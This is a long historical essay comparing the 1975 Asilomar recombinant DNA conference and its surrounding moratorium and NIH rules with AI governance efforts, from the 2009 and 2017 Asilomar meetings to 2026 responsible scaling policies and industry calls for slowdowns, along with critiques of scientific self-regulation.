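# Is the 1975 Asilomar Conference a Fair Precedent for AI Self-Governance?

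## What happened at Asilomar in 1975, and what followed?

The Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules was a four-day scientific meeting in Pacific Grove, California, in February 1975. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. The previous summer, some leading researchers in this new field had asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments. At Asilomar, about 140 scientists worked out the conditions for resuming them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the work, issued rules based on those conditions.

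People concerned with artificial intelligence (AI) have since looked to the episode for lessons. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared it with efforts to prepare for the effects of AI. Much depends on whether "Asilomar" means the four-day conference or the process around it, which ran from 1971 to about 1980 and included phone calls, open letters, city council hearings and many failed bills in Congress.

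### The experiment that Berg gave up

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was using SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to study how genes work in mammals. The virus also readily turns human cells malignant in culture, according to Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*. Berg and his graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and that biologists everywhere use in the laboratory. A plasmid, a small loop of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium, would carry the virus genes, and the multiplying bacteria would produce millions of identical copies for study.

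In June 1971 Mertz described the plan on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, alarming her teacher there, the virologist Robert Pollack. Distillations' *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a podcast history from the Science History Institute, describes the fear that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape the laboratory, settle in people's intestines and spread cancer from person to person. Berg's laboratory strain, K12, was supposedly too weak to live outside a culture dish, but it might pass its plasmid to a hardier strain before it died. Nobody could rule this out, though there was no evidence that any of it would happen.

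Pollack telephoned Berg, and by Pollack's account the first conversation was unpleasant. Berg then consulted colleagues and friends and could not convince himself that the risk was zero. He later said that he would have taken the risk for himself but doubted that he could take it for the people working around him. He called off the experiment in December 1971, according to Distillations, or in early 1972, according to Peterson.

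Berg continued working with recombinant DNA but did not put SV40 into *E. coli*. *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a *Distillations* magazine article from the same institute, reports that his laboratory spliced bacterial genes into SV40 DNA in 1972, making the first artificial hybrid of its kind.

### From a private halt to a public one

Berg's original method was laborious and required six enzymes, so few other laboratories could have copied it. Then Mertz and her colleague Ronald Davis found that one enzyme, EcoR1, leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, and that these ends rejoin by themselves. By 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, were using the enzyme to splice plasmids and copy them in *E. coli*. They and their collaborators soon did the same with DNA from an African frog.

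Boyer described the work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a closed scientific meeting in New Hampshire. Peterson reports that another participant said they could now put together any DNAs they wanted. The organisers, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, found half an hour for the subject on the last morning, when many people had already left. Those present agreed to write to the National Academy of Sciences and ask for an expert panel on the hazards. Only a slim majority wanted to make the letter public, and it appeared in *Science* that September.

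(There was also an earlier Asilomar conference, in January 1973, at which about 100 scientists discussed the laboratory hazards of tumour viruses. It dealt with recombinant DNA only in passing.)

The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. By then other laboratories were writing to ask for plasmids, and some of them planned the same tumour-virus experiment that Berg had abandoned, according to Time's *Doomsday*. The committee's answer, with eleven signatures, came out in July 1974. In it Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment:

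- building new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that the strain did not already have, or that combined resistances to useful antibiotics in ways unknown in nature;
- linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

Berg's SV40 plan fell under the virus heading. The halt did not cover joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, as in the frog experiment; the signatories asked only that colleagues weigh such plans carefully. So the 1974 moratorium, as people came to call it (the letter does not use the word), covered only some recombinant DNA research. It had no end date and was to last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The signatories conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They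 also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year.

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". The field was small, and its leaders knew most of the people in it. In Britain, where smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory the year before and killed two people, the Medical Research Council in effect banned the listed experiments. Peterson notes that one commercial supplier packed its enzymes with a notice that customers were not to use them for the work named in the letter.

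### Four days in February

The conference opened on Monday 24 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by the organisers Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. Peterson gives 153, including 16 journalists and four lawyers. David Baltimore, the MIT biologist who chaired the opening, also said from the platform that there were 16 reporters. Nearly all the other participants were scientists who did recombinant DNA research, were thinking of doing it or knew something about its dangers. A few worked for companies, including Merck and General Electric. Everyone came by invitation, and the reporters had to agree to publish nothing until the meeting was over.

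Baltimore also told the participants that they would not discuss biological weapons or the genetic engineering of human beings. Commercial uses were excluded too, according to the historian Matthew Cobb in the Distillations podcast. These exclusions left laboratory safety as the subject of the meeting. Berg said decades later that the choice was deliberate, since time was short and such applications seemed too speculative in 1975 to be worth discussing.

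Three working groups had prepared papers, on plasmids, animal viruses and DNA from higher organisms, and they disagreed. The plasmid group proposed six classes of experiment and wanted nobody to attempt the most dangerous class for the time being. The virus group thought most of its experiments could go ahead under the precautions already used for tumour viruses, though one member, Andrew Lewis, filed a minority report asking for more data first. Two ideas eased the disagreement. One was to grade experiments by risk, so people no longer had to vote for or against recombinant DNA as a whole. The other came from Sydney Brenner, a British organiser, who proposed breeding bacteria and plasmids that would die outside the laboratory. Cohen was unimpressed and said the talk of safer strains had a tone of waiting for the Messiah.

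On Wednesday evening the lawyers spoke. Alexander Capron told the scientists that the group was not competent to set a ratio of risk to benefit, since that was a decision for society, and that freedom of thought did not include freedom to injure other people. Roger Dworkin warned that federal workplace law required employers to keep laboratories free from hazards, not just "reasonably free". If someone was harmed, he said, a scientist and a university could both be sued for millions of dollars, before a jury of "experts in nothing". Berg recalled that the lawyers badly frightened the audience.

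The organisers sat up that night drafting a statement. On Thursday morning, the participants went through it section by section. Another group was due to use the room at noon. Some organisers were wary of voting, but Brenner insisted, and the participants voted by show of hands. A very large majority supported the main recommendation. Grace names three who voted against the document as a whole: Cohen, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. Cohen and Watson had both signed the 1974 letter.

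The participants voted for a provisional text by a show of hands. The five organisers then rewrote it, using the votes and some written comments. They left out a section on monitoring compliance because the participants had not discussed it and it applied mainly to American institutions.

### The rules, and one experiment under them

The final version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), is based on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Containment means keeping organisms from escaping. It can be physical (cabinets, filters, airlocks) or biological (hosts and carriers that cannot thrive outside the laboratory). The statement sets out four tiers of containment.

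| Tier | Expected hazard | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Well understood and very small | Lab coats, no food or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | New kinds of organism, but no sign of greater danger | No pipetting by mouth, staff-only access, cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Existing carriers allowed until safer ones arrive |
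| Moderate | A real chance of a harmful organism | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure kept below that outside | Only hosts and carriers with impaired growth outside the laboratory |
| High | Potentially severe harm | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste | Only rigorously tested hosts and carriers that stay confined |

Berg's abandoned plan to link the DNA of an animal virus to a bacterial plasmid and grow the result in *E. coli* would have needed a moderate-risk laboratory, as well as a host and a plasmid shown to grow poorly outside it. The organisers expected suitable strains "in the near future", so in February 1975 the experiment was permitted but could not begin until they were available. However, a researcher who isolated a piece of SV40 DNA, purified it and showed that it did not turn cells cancerous could attach it to an existing plasmid immediately in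 a moderate-risk laboratory, then move to a low-risk one once safer strains were available. The frog experiment needed only low-risk containment and the safest available host, because the DNA came from a cold-blooded animal.

The statement deferred three kinds of experiments that fell outside the tiers: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

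Grace writes that the meeting ended the moratorium, while *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the meeting as "extending" it. The summary statement supports Grace. Berg and colleagues framed the question as whether the pause should end, and reported agreement that "most of the work" should proceed with safeguards. Virus experiments and most antibiotic-resistance experiments moved from a general halt into the tiers. Of the work that the 1974 letter had put on hold, only the toxin genes clearly stayed on the deferred list, to which the meeting added dangerous pathogens and large cultures. "Extending" is wrong as a description of what the participants decided, though it partly describes the practice, because high-containment laboratories were scarce and expensive and the weakened strains did not yet exist.

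### Guidelines, a city council and Congress

The day after the conference, the NIH's new advisory committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules, so federally funded work could in principle resume. Peterson dates the actual resumption to mid-1976, after the permanent rules came out. The permanent rules took sixteen months to write. Many biologists thought a mid-1975 draft was weaker than what they had agreed at Asilomar; Berg objected, and 48 others signed a protest. The committee tightened the text in December. The NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, then submitted it to a second panel, whose members included a judge, two ethicists and two college students, and invited groups such as the Sierra Club to comment.

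The NIH released its Guidelines on 23 June 1976. It had no legal power to regulate anyone, so it made compliance a condition of its funding. Private companies that took no NIH money could ignore the rules. Singer (1977) urged in a letter that the rules apply to all recombinant DNA research, including industry's. Cobb notes in Distillations that Britain, France and Germany wrote similar rules into law.

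On the evening the Guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing. Harvard University wanted to build a containment laboratory there, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, argued that the public should have a major role in the decision. Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month local moratorium and a citizen review board. The board's members included a nun, an engineer and a community activist. They visited laboratories, staged a debate between Baltimore and the biologist George Wald, who opposed the research, and heard more than 100 hours of testimony. In February 1977 the city passed an ordinance on the board's advice. It allowed the research under the federal terms and added local requirements, including a biohazards committee and regular inspections. Issues in Science and Technology lists similar civic groups in Ann Arbor, Bloomington, Madison, Princeton,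 Berkeley and San Diego.

Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA by 1978, according to Distillations, but none passed. In early 1977, Representative Richard Ottinger proposed punishing breaches of the Guidelines with prison and fines of up to $50,000. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission of eleven, most of them not scientists, to license laboratories. Legislators disagreed with one another, and scientists lobbied hard to leave regulation to the NIH. Berg and others testified against controls on the content and methods of research. Kennedy eventually withdrew support for his own bill.

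Meanwhile, none of the feared organisms appeared. Scientists at workshops in 1977 and 1978 reviewed the evidence and generally concluded that the worst cases would not happen. In an unpublished sequel to the 1974 letter, drafted in February 1978, Berg counted more than 250 recombinant DNA studies with no sign of harm to people or the environment. The NIH relaxed the Guidelines by the end of that year, especially for work in *E. coli*, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. By then it was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects.

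## How have AI researchers and companies used the precedent?

Between 1974 and 1976, biologists combined a halt, a closed meeting of experts and a set of rules graded by risk. AI researchers and companies have since adopted these elements one or two at a time, starting with the meeting.

### The 2009 panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. He set up a panel to study AI's long-term effects on society. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, 19 of whom met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009 after several months of emails and phone calls.

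pbokelly (2009), in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, a blog post, quotes a New York Times report that the group "purposefully evoked" the 1975 conference by choosing Asilomar. The panel's two chairs gave a more modest account. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, wrote that they picked the site mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", and also for what it stood for: the social responsibility of scientists. They hoped to produce a report as crisp and readable as the one from 1975. "However, the symbolism stops there," they added. The biologists had met during a moratorium, with their field moving fast. AI researchers in 2009 thought their own progress had been gradual and, measured against earlier hopes, somewhat disappointing.

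The panel's findings fit that mood. Members were sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and about any large-scale loss of control over AI. One subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. But the panel wanted more research on topics such as checking how complex systems will behave, privacy, and malicious software that can learn. Under its terms of reference, which AAAI published, the panel was also meant to consider guidelines for research and policies to constrain autonomous systems. In their interim report, the chairs proposed no guidelines, no such policies and no halt.

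The 2009 panel followed the 1975 conference in holding a small meeting of leading researchers at Asilomar. But Berg's committee had warned the public in 1974 about a danger that few people outside the field had heard of, while the 2009 panel was responding to fears from outside the field that it thought were exaggerated.

Bart Selman, who co-chaired the 2009 meeting, described it in *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a talk, as "modeled after" the 1975 one. He recalled a general feeling that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. Five years later, according to Selman, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had started to work. By then the panel had led to more study, though not to rules. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traces that long-running project back to the panel.

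### The 2017 conference and its principles

The next group to meet at Asilomar wanted to agree on a text. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, held its Beneficial AI conference there from 5 to 8 January 2017. Horvitz and Selman sat on the scientific organising committee. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* reports that the organisers chose the venue because of the 1975 conference.

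The conference was about as big as the one in 1975. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), the institute's own account, lists about 157 people, and the 1975 organisers counted 155 at theirs. The list leaves out Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory DeepMind, who gave a talk. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, spoke on a panel, as did Sam Altman and Elon Musk. In 2026, all four called for slower AI development.

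The guests came from more fields than in 1975, when nearly everyone apart from the reporters was a scientist close to the research. They included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the economist Jeffrey Sachs, several philosophers, and officials of Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union. But the meeting was still closed. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) page describes its conferences as "invite-only", and the organisers published talks only with the speaker's approval, under a privacy rule they called the "FrieNDA". The 1975 organisers had let reporters sit in.

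The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains how the participants arrived at their text:

1. The organisers collected opinions from existing reports on how to manage AI, looked for overlaps and drafted a list of principles.
2. They surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the list heavily.
3. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles. They improved some, added others and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same one.
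4. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version, and kept only principles that at least 90% of the participants supported.

Twenty-three principles passed, among them that people should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons and that designers should make sure the goals of highly autonomous systems align with human values.

Requiring 90% agreement in such a mixed group favours general wording, and people could support the same sentence for different reasons. For example, the "capability caution" principle advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, liked it because he thought safety researchers should prepare for the worst case. Dan Weld, another computer scientist, also agreed with it but said it "bothers me" because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more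 worried about job losses and terrorists.

The participants in 1975 had the narrower task of deciding which experiments could go ahead and under what precautions, and many of them wanted to do those experiments. Quartz similarly argued that the biologists attached risk estimates and safety rules to particular kinds of work, while the AI conference produced only principles. In Quartz's view, AI still needed industry-wide agreement on which research is hazardous and how to limit it. The 2017 conference also had no halt on research to end, and no body like the NIH was ready to make its principles conditions of funding.

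Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that the institute's work as a whole follows the Asilomar approach. The institute held an invitation-only meeting, then issued guiding principles, then called for a temporary pause while experts write rules. They criticize the institute for this, and their objections are part of the wider dispute over who gets to govern a technology. Their description of the sequence is accurate, though in biology the pause came before the meeting.

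### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It opened by citing the Asilomar AI Principles, one of which is that advanced AI should be planned for "with commensurate care and resources", and said that nobody was doing this. The letter has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

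The plan resembled the events of 1974 to 1976. Laboratories would pause their largest training runs while they and independent experts wrote shared safety protocols. Like the 1974 moratorium, the pause would be partial, and other AI research could continue.

In other ways the institute asked for more than Berg's committee had. It wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and protocols that independent experts would audit. It said that if the laboratories did not act quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". The 1974 letter contained no such threat, and the committee relied on scientists to comply. The 2023 letter also said that decisions about whether to develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace people "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". That is hard to reconcile with the Asilomar model, in which the experts write the first rules for their own work.

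The letter did not mention the 1975 conference. A footnote on technologies that society had already paused listed human cloning, changes to the human germline (which children inherit), gain-of-function research (which can make microbes more dangerous) and eugenics, but not recombinant DNA. The Future of Life Institute made the comparison nine days later in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). In answer to whether anyone had done something like this before, it wrote: "Look no further than the 1975 Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA."

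The answer is imprecise about the history. It places the hazards that led to the halt in "the 60's and 70's", although nobody made recombinant DNA until the early 1970s. It also says that scientists and "government experts" used the conference to prohibit certain experiments, but the participants let most of the work resume. The letter of July 1974 is therefore a better precedent for a pause than the conference.

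The journalist Michael Rogers (2023) called the 1974 letter "a first in the history of science" and wrote that half a century later it had happened again.

The two letters had different kinds of authors, however. The 1974 signatories worked in or close to the field and asked colleagues to join them in holding back. The institute's staff wrote the 2023 letter after consulting AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both university professors, and the heads of several non-profits. They were mostly asking other people to stop. The institute said in its FAQ that it believed the leading laboratories would like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to carry on. No industry-wide pause followed.

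### Safety levels modelled on biology

In September 2023, six months after the letter, one of those laboratories, Anthropic, published its own rules for when it would stop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called the rules a responsible scaling policy (RSP). It was the first RSP, a type of policy that ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic called its grades AI Safety Levels and said it had modelled them "loosely" on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for work with dangerous biological materials.

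The four biosafety levels look much like the four containment tiers of 1975. Both run from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed rooms and airlocks. However, both built on precautions that biologists already had for dangerous microbes and tumour viruses before Asilomar. Anthropic took its model from biosafety in general, so the 1975 conference influenced it only indirectly, if at all.

The comparison also has a practical limit. A biologist in 1975 could usually place an experiment in a tier before starting it, based on the DNA's source and host. An AI company has to test a model to find out what it can do, and the tests may miss something. Anthropic (2026) reported that, in its first year under the policy, some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and one round had finished three days late. It judged the risk from these lapses to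 be minimal.

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes how the first policy also committed the company to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for the level they had reached. Of all the ways the AI field has borrowed from Asilomar, this commitment came closest to combining a halt with graded rules. But it covered only one company, which had written the rules, ran the tests and would decide when the commitment applied.

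Anthropic gave up that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the July 2026 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

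The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are, roughly, models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
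- **Its competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic's policy does not require a delay in the situation that worries people most, a close race against at least one careless rival. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to do so. The scientists who signed the 1974 letter held back without requiring proof that everyone else would stop.

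Anthropic has also reduced the role of its graded safety levels. It still uses them to describe the safeguards on its existing models. Level 3 safeguards, for instance, include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and security measures to protect the model itself. For future models, it has dropped the lists of required controls as "overly rigid" and now prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue about the risk. The 1975 statement specified precautions such as gloves or an airlock, which an inspector could check. Whether an argument is strong enough is a matter of judgement, and the policy acknowledges that developers may differ widely on what counts as good risk assessment. It suggests that outside bodies should eventually decide.

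RSPs do resemble the Asilomar rules in that governments have built on both. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks of this kind have served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the European Union's AI Act, much as the statement from Asilomar did for the NIH's rules.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, staff at leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for outside help to slow down. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building the most advanced models. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was among them. The total soon passed 1,200. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reprints the text.

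The letter says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this will speed up progress. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but were not asking for an immediate slowdown.

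The signatories of this letter are closer to those of the 1974 letter than the 2023 signatories were, because they do the work that they might want to slow. But Berg and his colleagues wrote to fellow scientists and offered to stop, whereas the AI staff wrote to a government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the staff acknowledged that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone, and that they wanted Washington to back an international framework. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company itself had helped shape the wording.

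Amodei went further in a 3,800-word essay on 12 September. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). His central demand was that AI developers "must slow the pace" at which they make their models more capable (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). He also called for independent auditors and global cooperation on rules. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all wrote on social media that they agreed a slower pace was needed.

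This was a call to slow down, whereas the biologists had named two types of experiment and stopped doing them. Anyone can tell whether a laboratory is complying with such a list. Checking whether a laboratory has slowed down is harder without agreement on how to measure progress and how much is too much.

Commentators made the comparison with genetics. In October, Fountain (2026) asked on US public radio, in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, whether AI leaders could follow the scientists' example. KASU's *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026) discussed the same theme the next day. Fountain described the AI companies' position as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everybody does. Anthropic had used the same term in its policy to explain why it would no longer promise to pause alone.

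## Was Asilomar self-serving, and does the charge carry over to AI?

Anthropic wrote its own scaling policy, much as the biologists of 1975 wrote the first version of the rules they would work under. Senator Edward Kennedy objected to the biologists' arrangement that year, calling their effort commendable but inadequate because the issues went far beyond their technical competence. "In fact they were making public policy," he said. "And they were making it in private." Stilgoe (2023) quotes Kennedy in an article on how to regulate AI.

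*A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that the historian Luis Campos told a meeting at Asilomar, fifty years after the conference, that people remember it in three ways: as a model of responsible self-governance, as a needless disruption of science, or as an elitist, self-serving attempt to escape regulation. The last view is common in science and technology studies (STS), the academic study of how science, technology and society shape one another. It combines the claims that the scientists acted to keep outside regulators away, that they reduced the question to laboratory safety, and that they treated the public as an audience. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

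### Keeping regulators away

Participants supplied much of the evidence about motives. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology", and *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, treats this fear as the reason for their precautions. Grace found that both attendees and critics often name avoiding outside regulation as a large motive. When one working group disagreed with the conference's recommendations, the organisers would not publish the minority view at length beside them. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, suggested that the organisers were afraid a visible split would prompt others to take control.

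The scientists were also poor judges of their own work. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that people thought their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be. This could be because everyone knew most about their own experiments, but Grace points out that a discussion among experts should then have settled the matter quickly. Berg attributed it to self-serving behaviour. Pollack, whose telephone call had first raised the alarm, described a "shade" that comes over one's eyes, and admitted that he would probably have rationalised his worries away if his own research had been at stake.

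The scientists had a motive and a bias, but whether these explain what they did depends on the stage of the process. Berg gave up his experiment because a colleague objected to it, and his committee then announced the hazards publicly. People who only wanted to keep legislators away could have said nothing, and some scientists did think that talking to the public was risky. The committee kept its list of deferred experiments short, partly so that colleagues would accept it, but anyone organising a voluntary halt would have to do something similar. By February 1975 the motives were more mixed, and the lawyers had made the scientists afraid of being sued.

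The charge fits best in 1977, when scientists lobbied Congress to leave regulation to the NIH. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies at Harvard, Krishanu Saha and J. Benjamin Hurlbut write in *CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 essay on the gene-editing tool in Issues in Science and Technology, that for many American biomedical scientists, showing that self-regulation worked was "a tactic for avoiding premature legislative intervention". The tactic succeeded in that Congress passed no law.

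Several leading scientists had the opposite complaint. Watson and Lederberg opposed both the pause and the meeting declaring anything at all, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, a history article. Cohen and Boyer objected to the process. Henry Bourne, who wrote a book on the period, concluded from their accounts that the atmosphere was so unpleasant that people were afraid to speak their minds or vote as they believed. If Bourne is right, the large majority for the recommendations is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. But the complaint also makes it hard to see the conference as a profession uniting to protect its own interests, since the organisers were pressing restraint on colleagues who did not want it. Cohen and Boyer also had interests of their own, since they had applied for a patent on the technique in 1974.

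Watson's side can also point out that the dangers were, in Grace's judgment, close to non-existent, though people still disagree about whether the scientists could have known this at the time. That outcome makes self-interest hard to judge. The biologists gave up some months of work on certain experiments and accepted some expensive precautions, but then the research came to look safer. Nobody found out whether they would have stopped a large part of it if it had gone on looking dangerous, and Grace thinks the answer is unclear.

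### Reducing the question to laboratory safety

Nobody disputes that the organisers kept the agenda narrow. They said so at the time. The argument is about what it cost.

Jasanoff and colleagues argue that when experts limit a debate to the risks they know best, they also decide who is qualified to take part. Everyone else has to defer to them, and people who raise other worries seem to misunderstand the science. The excluded questions still come up later. Jasanoff and colleagues' main example is genetically modified crops. The 1975 participants did not consider the deliberate release of engineered organisms because they felt they could not reliably assess the risks. When companies began to sell the crops, opponents wrecked research plots and organized boycotts, countries restricted imports, and a case went to the World Trade Organization. Another excluded question was who would benefit.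 Insulin was the first major medical product of recombinant DNA, and 35 years later some Americans still could not afford it.

Part of this is overstated. The essay states that the difference between laboratory and industrial scale never entered the discussion, yet the 1975 statement deferred some work with cultures of more than ten litres. The crop example is also weaker evidence than it seems. Jasanoff and colleagues accept that medical biotechnology won more political acceptance than agricultural biotechnology. Both grew out of the same research and the same narrow conference, so the 1975 agenda cannot by itself explain why people fought much more over agricultural biotechnology.

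Berg and Baltimore replied that the conference worked because its agenda was narrow. Scientists could agree on containment because it was a scientific question. Neither thought the method would suit a subject such as stem-cell research, where people disagree about morals. This defends the conference well but does little to defend it as a model, because it rules out most of the subjects for which people later wanted a similar conference.

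Alexander Capron, who lectured to the scientists on risk and society in 1975, largely agreed about why the conference succeeded. In a 2015 article excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), he wrote that a group dominated by scientists was "too self-interested and unrepresentative" to decide about altering human embryos.

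Baltimore had a chance to try a wider agenda on the committee that organised a 2015 summit on human gene editing. The committee declared that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to make babies without proof of safety and "broad societal consensus". When the organisers arrived in Hong Kong for the second summit in November 2018, they learned that He Jiankui, a Chinese researcher they had invited to speak, had already done so. Twin girls had been born a month earlier. Baltimore told the audience that the scientific community had failed to regulate itself. Baltimore and Robin Lovell-Badge describe these events in a chapter of *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science* (Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza, 2025). The 2015 committee had included the social question in its statement, but it could not make anyone comply.

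### The public as an audience

Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that Asilomar taught scientists to settle controversies with technical knowledge and to treat the public's knowledge as secondary. She says people lose trust because they feel that science policy affects them deeply but that they have little chance to shape it. Ford School of Public Policy's *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar's legacy* (2025) summarises her talk, including the claim that only scientists attended the conference. Lawyers and reporters also attended, but their presence hardly amounted to public participation. Critics also noticed that the organisers had left out relevant scientists from outside the field, such as experts in health and the environment.

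In *Taking responsibility*, published in *Science* for Asilomar's anniversary, Hurlbut (2025) grants that self-regulation may win the public's acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a time, but argues that in the long run it has produced "reactive distrust".

Berg believed the reverse, that biologists earned a great deal of trust by drawing attention to the dangers of their own work and would have had much less if somebody else had raised the alarm. He also thought the press had been essential, because without it the conference would have looked like "a secretive meeting of scientists". The reporters' presence weakens Kennedy's complaint that the scientists made policy in private, but it does not refute Parthasarathy's, since people who read about a decision afterwards have still had no part in it. So much else has happened to biology since 1975 that it would be hard to credit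 or blame one conference for a rise or fall in trust.

The historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser, who compared AI with earlier technologies in *Issues in Science and Technology*, think that recombinant DNA was governed well mostly because of citizens and local officials, and only in small part because scientists policed themselves. The Cambridge review board met in public twice a week through the autumn of 1976, and its members knew that the city might ban the research if they could not agree on rules. Residents did not simply adopt the NIH Guidelines in any of the cities that held such reviews. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025), a history of regulation around Boston, likewise finds that the local rules helped the industry to operate there.

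Critics and historians partly disagree about whether the public had any influence. Jasanoff and colleagues doubt that the few public representatives the NIH added to its advisory committee had any, and call them "token". They may be right about the committee, but the residents of Cambridge did have influence, winning stricter rules than the federal ones. That doesn't vindicate the conference itself, because the city council, not Asilomar's organisers, let the residents take part.

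### From recombinant DNA to AI

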